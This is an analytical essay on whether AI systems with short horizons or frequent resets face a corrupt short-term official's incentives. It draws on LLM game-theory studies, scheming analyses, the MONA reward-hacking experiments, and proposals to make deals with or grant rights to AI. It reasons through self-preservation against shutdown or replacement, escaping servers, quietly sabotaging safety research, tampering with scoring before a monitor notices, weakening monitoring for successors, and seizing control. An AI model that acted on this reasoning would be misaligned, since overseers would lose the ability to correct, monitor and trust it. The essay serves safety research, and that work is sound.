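In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) varied how long matches were likely to last. They entered language models in seven prisoner's dilemma tournaments against ten simple programs, such as one that copies its opponent's previous move. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the prompt for each move gave the chance that the match would end after that round. The models made almost 32,000 choices and wrote a short explanation before each one. The table gives the cooperation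 rates of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini.

| Chance of ending after each round | Chance of another round | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 0.75 | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 0.25 | 2.2% | 95.7% |

With these payoffs, players can sustain cooperation only if the chance of another round is at least 0.5, and only the last row falls below that. Gemini's choices changed as the theory predicts, but GPT-4o mini cooperated most when the game was likely to end soonest. In one explanation it cited the 75 per cent chance of ending, then chose to cooperate because doing so might build trust. The more successful players increased in number after each phase of a tournament, and by the third phase of the shortest games no GPT-4o mini players were left.

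Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, and the mix of opponents changed as the successful players multiplied. This matters less in the shortest games, which averaged 1.3 rounds, because most choices there were opening moves with no earlier play to respond to.

They also argue that the models were reasoning and not just repeating what they had read, since no published account covers matches between such models with a random end. The models' explanations offer some support. In the 25 per cent tournaments, Gemini cooperated 62.5 per cent of the time when its explanation mentioned the horizon and 81.6 per cent when it did not. But the payoffs are the standard ones, and the advice to cheat when the future is short is common in the literature on this game, so a model that had only absorbed that advice would produce the same figures.

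### Ten rounds, announced in advance

Teo's experiment shows what absorbed advice might look like. Versions of Qwen 2.5, a family of openly available models, played the ten-round public goods game. Some prompts gave the number of rounds, some gave a chance of continuing, and some gave no information about the end. The instruction-trained version of the largest model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 more tokens out of 20 when the game had no fixed end. Smaller models contributed the same either way. Even the largest did not contribute less when the prompt marked the final round, apart from one result that Teo treats as noise. Contributions also did not decline over the game the way they do among people.

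The largest model responded to the type of game but not to how many rounds remained. An official who behaved like this would steal a little more throughout a fixed term, but no more on his last day than on any other. The result may be specific to Qwen 2.5, and the largest version tested is small compared with leading models.

Leading models can change their behaviour in a known last round. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games and told them how many rounds each game would last. In the ten-round cooperation games, Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87 per cent of the time in round one, more than 54 per cent of the time in every round up to the ninth, and never in round ten. OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 3 per cent of the time in every round. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated nearly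 100 per cent of the time in round one and still did so 57 per cent of the time in round ten, compared with 10 to 20 per cent for people.

Affonso suggests that Anthropic's training may have made cooperation a goal in its own right for Claude, but says the model may instead not be applying the reasoning about last rounds. It is also unclear from the figures how much of Claude's decline was due to the ending. The leading models played against fixed programs, some of which cheat. Claude cooperated 93 per cent of the time after a partner had cooperated and 4.5 per cent of the time after a partner had cheated. If six in ten partners cooperated in round nine, those rates would give about 57 per cent cooperation in round ten, even with no last-round effect. Gemini's sudden drop between rounds nine and ten is much harder to explain without the ending.

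Each leading model played each opponent only once per game, so the exact percentages are uncertain. They also may not apply to later models, because cooperation changed greatly between versions. It fell from 50 to 1.5 per cent over successive versions of OpenAI's small models and rose from 8 to 57 per cent over those of Google's fast models.

*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) also found that cooperation collapsed in the final rounds of a ten-round game among three agents. *SODE* (2026) proposes to test whether models would learn to cheat earlier over many games, as people slowly do. In every episode, five agents would play one ten-round match with each other, and the test would track the round in which each first cheats. Some agents would have instructions to keep cooperating, much like the stubborn players in Mao and colleagues' experiment.

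### Hidden endings and leading prompts

Many researchers avoid the last-round effect by not telling players when the game will end. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models played 15 rounds without knowing when the game would stop, and cooperated 89 to 95 per cent of the time right to the end. The paper's first version mistakenly compared this with the theory for a known last round, which predicts cheating throughout. The revised version corrects the mistake, because cooperation is reasonable for a player who thinks the game may well go on.

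*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) tells its agents only that the number of periods is unknown, though the real limit is ten. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) runs thirty rounds and tells its agents that there is a good chance of another round each time. Dal Bó objected to hidden endings in experiments on people because the experimenter cannot tell what the players believe about the end. The objection applies equally to models. If a model cooperates for thirty rounds, the researcher does not know whether it treated the game as endless or paid no attention to the end.

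Other prompts come close to supplying the answer. The instructions in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) include the discount factor and whether the game is finite, and they direct agents to use backward induction (reasoning round by round from the end) if it is. Agents that cheat late may only be following these instructions. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) argues more broadly that researchers should check whether their findings survive changes in wording. Its example varies the agents' personas, the description of the game and the format of the memory in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with fixed payoffs. A last-round effect that disappeared under a different persona would be weak evidence about the model itself.

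### Points that buy nothing

Dal Bó's students played for money. Under one set of payoffs, a student lost 12.5 cents by cooperating with a partner who cheated, which was enough to make him think about the next round. A language model cannot spend its points and loses nothing when the match stops. The chance of ending given in its prompt describes the future of the character it is playing. Payne and Alloui-Cros gave their models no memory beyond the current match, whether the chance of ending was 10 or 75 per cent, so only the description of the models' circumstances changed between tournaments.

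Gemini's fall from 85 to 2 per cent therefore shows that a model can use a stated horizon to work out a strategy, but not that later consequences matter to the model itself. Tests in which an AI agent expects to be replaced address whether they do more directly, though these tests too can rely on a situation that is only described to the agent.

A time horizon described in a prompt could still matter in practice if a company gives a model a goal and a deadline. The prompts in Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments set the goal of scoring as many points as possible, so Gemini was pursuing the researchers' goal when it cheated. A model negotiating for a company that will never deal with the same supplier again could likewise cheat the supplier on the company's behalf. The short horizon and the motive to exploit it would then be the company's, whereas for a governor in his last year both are his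 own.

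## Whether AI systems with short horizons or frequent resets face the same incentive

An AI system would face a Roman governor's incentive to extract quickly only if it had goals of its own and its approaching end mattered to those goals. Otherwise, it could still act on its operator's incentive.

### Running time, training and goals

A language model consists of a large set of numbers, called weights, which its developer sets by training. While running, the model also uses a context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once, which includes its instructions, the messages so far and its own earlier output. A reset ends the run and starts another without the memory built up in the first. It normally clears the context window but leaves the weights unchanged, so the new run begins with the same trained tendencies. When a developer replaces a model, the new one has different weights.

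An episode is the stretch of activity over which training rewards a system's behaviour. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) asks whether AI systems might behave well in training in order to gain power later, and distinguishes two senses of "episode". The intuitive episode is whatever unit the developer chooses, such as a game of chess. The incentivized episode, which Carlsmith normally means, is the stretch over which training actually penalises a model for ignoring consequences. If training lasts from January to July, the incentivized episode cannot exceed six months, because nothing that happens later can affect the weights. Developers can accidentally lengthen it by going back to correct old rewards, since training then begins to favour models that take account of those later corrections.

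A system's goals can extend beyond its training episode. Carlsmith gives the example of a model trained to collect as many gold coins as possible in ten minutes. Training might give it the goal of collecting coins for those ten minutes or for all time, since both could earn the same reward. Similarly, natural selection has been running for only a few billion years, but it produced people, some of whom plan for the next trillion.

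An AI system may run for an hour, have been trained on rewards over ten minutes, and pursue a goal that takes years. Saying that it "cares" about something means that it picks actions that make that thing more likely, whether or not it has feelings.

### What Verres had to look forward to

Verres had reason to steal in Sicily because he cared about what came after his term, had time to carry off the statues, and kept most of what he took through his long exile in Massilia.

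The statues Verres took from Sicily would have been worthless to him if he had expected to die without an heir on the day he left, unless he enjoyed them while he was there. He would also have gained little if the only thing worth taking had been a canal, which he couldn't carry away, or if the court had been certain to recover everything. Short tenure gave him less reason to wait, but it didn't by itself give him a reason to steal. An AI system can lack a future in which to use what it takes, something worth taking that it can carry past the end of its tenure, or a chance of keeping it. Which of these it lacks depends mostly on how far into the future its goals extend.

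### A system that cares only about the episode

Carlsmith considers a model that wants only reward on the current episode. If no AI system could take control from humans for at least six months, and the model's episode is shorter than that, it has no reason to help prepare a takeover, because the benefit would come after its episode ends. If it learned that other systems were planning one, it would report them if humans would reward it for doing so.

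A governor in his last month in office hurries to extract money because it will still be useful to him after he loses power. An AI model that has no use for anything after its episode ends is in nearly the opposite position, because the approaching end gives it no reason to pile up resources.

The end does remove one restraint, however. Suppose honest work earns the model 1 point, and tampering with the scoring earns 3 points unless a monitor notices before the episode is over, in which case it earns nothing. If the monitor notices one time in five, tampering earns

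0.8 × 3 = 2.4

on average, so the model tampers. An engineer who reads the logs a week later and retires the model does not alter this sum. Roman governors at least had to worry about the trial, and Brazilian mayors in their final term about prosecutors, but a punishment that arrives after the episode cannot deter a system that cares about nothing after the episode.

Carlsmith accepts that a model with a short horizon could pretend to be harmless, or even try to seize control, if that served its goal before the episode ended. The danger grows with the length of the episode, and developers who want systems to carry out long projects will have reason to train them on long episodes. Even a system with a modest goal, such as solving one mathematics problem correctly, might take over a great deal of computing power to check its answer repeatedly. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems,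 reported misconduct within a bounded task in its August 2026 investigation of OpenAI's agents.

Humans could easily expose an episode-limited system, which partly compensates for its incentive to misbehave. If they give it an opportunity to misbehave and credible evidence that doing so will earn reward, it will take the opportunity. Carlsmith calls this an honest test, because the offer is real and the system does better by accepting it. A system with longer plans might refuse in order to keep its reputation. The episode-limited system also has no motive to hide its abilities on tasks whose results humans can check. If they ask it to hack a computer and make a blue banana appear on the screen, it would only lose reward by failing on purpose.

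### Training that looks one step ahead

Developers can try to give AI systems short horizons deliberately. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes a way to do this in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from rewards. The method is meant to prevent reward hacking, or earning a high reward in a way the designer would reject if he understood it. It targets hacks that need two or more actions, where an early step sets up a later one.

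Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts each action to increase the whole stream of rewards that follows,

*r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …,

where γ is the discount factor. MONA, which stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, keeps only *r*₁ and adds an overseer's judgement of how useful the action looks for the rest of the task. The system can therefore learn to take steps that pay off later, as long as the overseer could see beforehand that they were sensible.

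In the first experiment, a small Gemini model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for writing valid, correct tests and for passing them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as ones that all had the same answer, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but higher on a separate set that measured whether the code worked.

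In another experiment the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan from the rewritten text alone. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer and cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training the model learned to convey nationality through its tone, describing the same finances as healthy for a Welsh applicant and worrying for an English one. When they changed only the nationality label, the ordinary model's accuracy collapsed. The MONA model, which had reached about the best score possible without nationality, was unaffected.

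A third experiment used a grid on which an agent earned 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and lost 0.01 for every move. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. An agent that pushed in one box in 10 moves without blocking the camera would earn 0.90, and one that spent 30 moves blocking the camera and pushing in both boxes would earn 1.70. An agent that looked only one step ahead, with good guidance from the overseer, pushed in a single box, while agents with long enough horizons blocked the camera.

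The language-model experiments are good evidence that the length of the horizon matters, because both versions received the same rewards and differed only in whether training passed the later reward back to the earlier action. In that respect the design resembles Dal Bó's die games.

The short-sighted systems behaved better, contrary to Olson's prediction. The misconduct in these experiments required preparation, and a system that places no value on the next step will not prepare. Human theft often requires preparation too. Rigging a tender in Brazil took a cooperative firm, and an official who expected to leave within weeks would be unlikely to look for one. Short horizons encourage people to take what they can get immediately, but discourage schemes that take time.

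MONA does not prevent hacks that take a single step. In the programming task, for example, the model could write code that prints the expected answers. The protection also failed when the overseer based its approval on the result of a frozen copy of the model playing the task forward, because the system learned to signal to the copy. MONA also limits ability. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, once played a move that looked like a blunder to the best players but turned out to be brilliant. A system that learns only from what humans foresee would be unlikely to find such a move. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend the method for today's systems.

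Short-horizon training limits only the period over which a model is rewarded. If developers have given the model a stable character, that character might pursue longer plans that the training never encouraged.

### Influence over people

Shortening an AI system's horizon can change which kind of misconduct is rewarded. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies systems that can alter the preferences of the people who judge them. In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. He dislikes them at first and scores the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a believer who scores each later exposure at +100. The total is zero after two exposures and +100 after three. A system that maximises Bob's scores as he gives them will therefore convert him whenever its horizon is longer than two steps.

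A system with a horizon of one step would leave Bob alone, but Carroll and colleagues warn that shorter horizons can create other incentives to influence people. Flattery is probably one result. A chatbot that gains only from the next rating has no reason to change what a user believes over several weeks, but it has a strong reason to agree with what he believes now. A chatbot that expected to advise him for years might gain more from being right. Flattery takes only one step, and Farquhar and colleagues list it among the problems MONA cannot solve.

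Choosing an AI system's horizon therefore resembles choosing an official's term, because no single length removes both the temptation to extract quickly from his subjects and the temptation to slowly corrupt the institutions around him.

### A system that expects its replacement

A system whose goals outlast its own run is in a position closer to that of Verres. The 2025 blog post *Making deals with early schemers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, calls a system a schemer if it hides aims that its developers would not accept. The post focuses on early schemers, which have less than about a 1 per cent chance of ending up with significant control over the future and should expect more capable successors to make them obsolete.

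An AI system that expects to be replaced has a reason to act soon. Suppose it has a goal its developers will never satisfy, and a 2 per cent chance of achieving it by escaping from their servers. If failure means deletion, and it would otherwise run for years doing work it values somewhat, trying to escape may not be worth the risk. If its developers will delete it next month anyway, it loses almost nothing by trying.

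Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, use the same reasoning to argue that lawmakers could not control such systems by threatening sanctions. A system that already expects its owner to switch it off has little more to lose by breaking the law. Banishment had a similar weakness in Rome, because the penalty was the same however much a governor stole.

Redwood Research's own scenario is less dramatic than this reasoning suggests. Its imaginary model, CoCo-Q, handles the engineering at an AI company in 2028 and never tries to take over. It finds security holes in its data centre but sees no way to turn them into lasting control, and the risk of getting caught deters it. Instead it sabotages work in small ways, especially in safety research, where humans have trouble judging quality. A later model, CoCo-R, takes over.

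CoCo-Q is like a governor who has a goal beyond his term but cannot carry anything off before it ends. Its horizon affects the form of its misconduct as much as the speed. Carlsmith calls such behaviour "early undermining" and gives the example of a system that plants a hidden weakness in a company's software for later use. An official with a month left in office could similarly sign a bad contract that pays his friends for twenty years.

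It is harder to say whether any existing system behaves like this. Salib and Goldstein point to tests by Alexander Meinke and colleagues in which leading models used deception and acted to preserve themselves when that helped with the goal in their instructions. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* tests (2025) included conditions in which a model faced replacement. Misconduct after a threat of replacement does not establish a short-tenure effect, because the threat might also provoke the model or suggest that the story calls for a betrayal. Isolating the effect requires comparing runs that have the same goal and opportunity and differ only in whether replacement is coming. Even then, the replacement exists only in the text the model reads, much as the chance of another round did in the tournaments.

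### Offering it a stake in the future

If an AI system misbehaves because it expects nothing after its replacement, its developer could offer it a later reward. Redwood Research proposes paying early scheming AIs to cooperate. The developer would donate money to a foundation, earmarked for the AI's purposes, and in exchange the AI would stop sabotaging research, reveal security holes and demonstrate how it could misbehave. Trustees would mostly hold the money until humans could check, perhaps years later with better tools, whether the AI had kept its side of the deal.

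If control of everything in the future is worth 100 to an AI and rebelling gives it a 1 per cent chance of getting that control, rebellion is worth 1. An offer of 3 is worth 1.5 if the AI thinks there is an even chance that the developer will honour it, so the AI should accept. A later system with a 40 per cent chance of success would need an offer worth more than 40, which is why the post focuses on early systems. If the early system's help cut the risk of a later takeover from 30 to 20 per cent, humans would gain 10 in exchange for 3.

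An easily satisfied AI would need even fewer resources. One that wanted only some modest form of wellbeing, or cared about a cause such as animal welfare, might value 3 per cent of the future's resources almost as highly as all of them.

The post acknowledges that the AI's time horizon limits the scheme. If the money arrives after five years and the AI's yearly discount factor is 0.5, the offer of 3 is worth about 0.09, or 0.05 after allowing for doubts about payment. The AI would then do better to gamble. Delayed payment, like the pension a corrupt official would forfeit, restrains only those patient enough to care about it.

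The developer's promise is also hard to believe, because a developer cannot bind itself to keep promises to a system it owns, just as Olson's autocrat could not bind himself to keep promises to his subjects. The foundation is meant to be an outside party that can make promises of its own. Resets add a difficulty that human negotiators do not face, because by default the AI forgets the conversation when the run ends, while the humans remember whatever it gave away. Redwood Research suggests carrying a summary of the agreement into later prompts, or training the model on documents about it, but says it is unclear how well this would work.

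*Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, an article in Transformer, a publication about AI, reports the simplest argument for trying to make them: an AI with no cooperative option is left with the uncooperative one. This seems to show that a cooperative option is necessary, but not that any available offer would be good enough.

### Rights to contract and own property

Salib and Goldstein want the law to prevent a conflict that a single developer cannot. They consider a company that owns an AI whose goals overlap with the company's by 40 per cent. If a replacement's goals would overlap by 80 per cent, the company will replace the AI. The AI knows this, so it has a reason to resist. Because the company expects resistance, it has a stronger reason to shut the AI down quickly. In their model, each side does best by striking first, even though both would be better off at peace.

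Salib and Goldstein argue that a legal right not to be switched off would be an insufficient remedy. Humans could not credibly promise to respect it as AI systems grew more powerful, and anything the AI gained from it would be a loss to humans. They instead propose the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, which corporations already have. An AI might provide a cure for a cancer in exchange for computing time to use as it liked. Each bargain leaves both sides better off, and both would lose the gains from future bargains if they went to war. Salib and Goldstein do not propose a peace treaty, because after a serious breach nobody would be left to sue.

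In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, players have reason to cooperate only if another round is likely enough. An AI that expects its owner to replace it before the next trade has no future trades to gain by cooperating. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* covers the harder case of bargains that a few developers or funders could start by themselves and might never repeat with the same system.

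Property changes this because it can go on serving an AI's goals after the AI has been replaced. A foundation could keep spending money on those goals, much as Verres went on enjoying stolen wealth in exile at Massilia. Whether this encourages restraint or theft depends on whether the AI would lose the property for misconduct. Redwood Research's plan to withhold payment until investigators have checked the AI's conduct therefore matters, because without it the AI could accept the money, sabotage the company and keep the benefits of both.

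*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes that an AI should own its weights and the computing resources it needs to exist, with a right as inalienable as a person's right over their own body. Such an AI could expect to stay, so its motive to act before being replaced would largely disappear. But humans would give up their power to replace a faulty system, which is the protection they most need if its goals turn out to be bad. A long horizon also doesn't guarantee restraint, since the Somozas and Trujillo held power for decades and still used it to enrich themselves.

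### Successors with the same goals

Frequent resets might not shorten the horizons of some AI systems. If a model's goals lie in its weights, clearing its context window leaves them in place, and the next run will have the same goals. Successive runs then resemble rulers in a dynasty, except that each heir is nearly identical to the last. Resetting such a model a hundred times a day shortens its running time and memory but not its horizon.

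The effect is easy to calculate if each successor shares the system's goals with a fixed probability. If the probability is zero, the system's goals have one run to live. If it is 99 per cent, they can expect

1 ÷ 0.01 = 100 runs.

Replacement by a new model is the harder case. Redwood Research thinks a system could expect a friendly successor if developers trained both similarly, or if the older system secretly shaped the newer one's training. It doubts the second route, because a developer with every advantage has already failed to give the older system the goals it intended. Similar training may not produce similar goals either. If many different goals would lead to the same good performance in training, two models may end up with different ones by chance, and developers could make this more likely by changing the training data between generations. A system that cares about its own survival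 gains nothing from an equally selfish successor, because the successor would care about its own survival instead.

If an AI system's goals carry over from one run to the next, a single run has little reason to hurry, unlike a governor with a short term. It can leave the extraction to a more capable successor and spend its time preparing, for example by weakening the monitoring or planting a flaw in a program, so the danger comes later. The lack of shared memory is still an obstacle, because each run must guess what earlier runs have done or find a message that the overseers have missed.

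An owner who relies on frequent resets needs to know where the system's goals are stored. Resets should work well if the system gets its goals from its instructions and keeps its record of progress in the context window, but they do much less if training has fixed the goals in the weights.

### A patient ruler and a patient subordinate

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) seems to contradict Olson. In its model, only sufficiently patient agents try to seize control, whereas Olson argues that patient rulers behave better than impatient ones.

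The model gives an AI agent a reward of 1 in every period that it runs. Humans shut it down with probability *p* in each period. If it stays cooperative, its expected reward is

1/(1 − γ(1 − *p*)).

It can instead fight for control at a one-time cost *C*, which also uses up the current period. The model assumes that it always wins, after which no one can shut it down, so fighting is worth

γ/(1 − γ) − *C*.

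If fighting shutdown carries no penalty, an AI system benefits from it when its discount factor γ exceeds 1/(1 + √*p*), where *p* is the risk of shutdown. With a 1 per cent risk, that threshold is about 0.91.

The table uses Saklakov's formula to show the largest cost, measured in periods of reward, that an agent would pay for control.

| Discount factor | 1% risk of shutdown each period | 10% risk | 50% risk |
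|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Would not fight | Would not fight | Would not fight |
| 0.9 | Would not fight | 3.7 | 7.2 |
| 0.99 | 48.8 | 89.8 | 97.0 |

The gain from control rises down each column as agents become more patient. It also rises across each row as their expected stay gets shorter, unless they are so impatient that they would never fight. The second pattern matches the short-tenure claim.

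Olson's ruler and Saklakov's agent differ in whether they already have control. The ruler controls the mill, and can take its value now or tax it later. Patience restrains him because it favours taxing it later. The agent must fight to secure any later income, and patience gives it more reason to fight by making that income worth more to it. Robinson's patient rulers likewise cared more about keeping power, and so built fewer roads.

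In Campante and colleagues' model, the ruler's discount factor is his chance of surviving the year in power, so a ruler who expects to lose power behaves just like an impatient one. But for Saklakov's agent, impatience and the risk of shutdown have opposite effects, because winning control removes the risk of shutdown but not the impatience.

The assumption that a takeover always succeeds matters a great deal. Suppose a failed attempt earns nothing, fighting has no other downside and the discount factor is 0.99. An agent facing a 1 per cent risk of shutdown would need a better than 51 per cent chance of winning, while one facing a 50 per cent risk would need just over 2 per cent. Frequent replacement thus makes attempts with poor odds more attractive, though it also leaves the agent less time to prepare one. Whether it is a good precaution depends on which effect is larger, and the model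 cannot be used to compare them because it assumes that every attempt succeeds.

Saklakov also assumes that the agent gets the same reward under human supervision as it would in control. A system whose goals survive every reset then has no reason to rebel, since its risk of shutdown is effectively zero and staying under supervision is worth slightly more than fighting. But a system with goals its developers dislike would probably achieve more in control. If control tripled its reward, a patient agent would want it even with no risk of shutdown.

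Olson's argument might apply to an AI once it had control. Olson's ruler spares his subjects because he lives on what they produce. Salib and Goldstein argue that human work could keep some value even after AI systems surpassed people at every task, because the systems would do better to concentrate on what they did best. If that is wrong, a long horizon would give a ruling AI no reason to look after people.

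### Whether current models have goals that last

All of this assumes that a system's goals stay the same long enough for it to have a horizon, which may not be true of current models. One sign is that GPT-4o mini was ready to cooperate in games that were about to end. Redwood Research thinks AI systems could be "fragmented", with a scheming persona in some contexts and a short-sighted, reward-seeking one in others. It also expects some models to agree to a deal for no particular reason, even though they have no sabotage to give up.

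If today's models drop their plans when the context changes, much of the reasoning about replacement does not yet apply to them, because they cannot hurry to finish those plans. Paying a model would not help either, because the persona that accepted the payment might not be the one doing the work. Carlsmith estimates a roughly 25 per cent chance that a model behaves well in training in substantial part to gain power later. That is a personal judgement, and it covers only somewhat better-than-human systems that pursue goals coherently and understand their own situation.

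The objection is weaker against misconduct within a single task. A governor whose goals changed every year could still rob his province within a year. Similarly, the models in Meinke and colleagues' tests needed a goal only for the length of the run, and they got that goal from their instructions.

The instability is also unlikely to last if companies get what they are paying for. A system that manages a project for months has to keep the same purpose through many resets, and developers will train for that. Carlsmith expects developers to have reasons to deliberately make models plan over long periods. If the goals they instil are the intended ones, a longer horizon would be welcome.

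Developers could test whether a model has lasting goals before relying on any of these arguments. In many separate runs, they could offer it a choice between a small donation now to a cause it favours and a larger one after it is replaced, and make the payments for real. If its choices stayed the same under different wordings and personas, and shifted sensibly with the size of the donation and the length of the delay, that would be evidence of a goal with a measurable horizon. If they changed with the wording, that would suggest the model had no settled goal that a short tenure could threaten.
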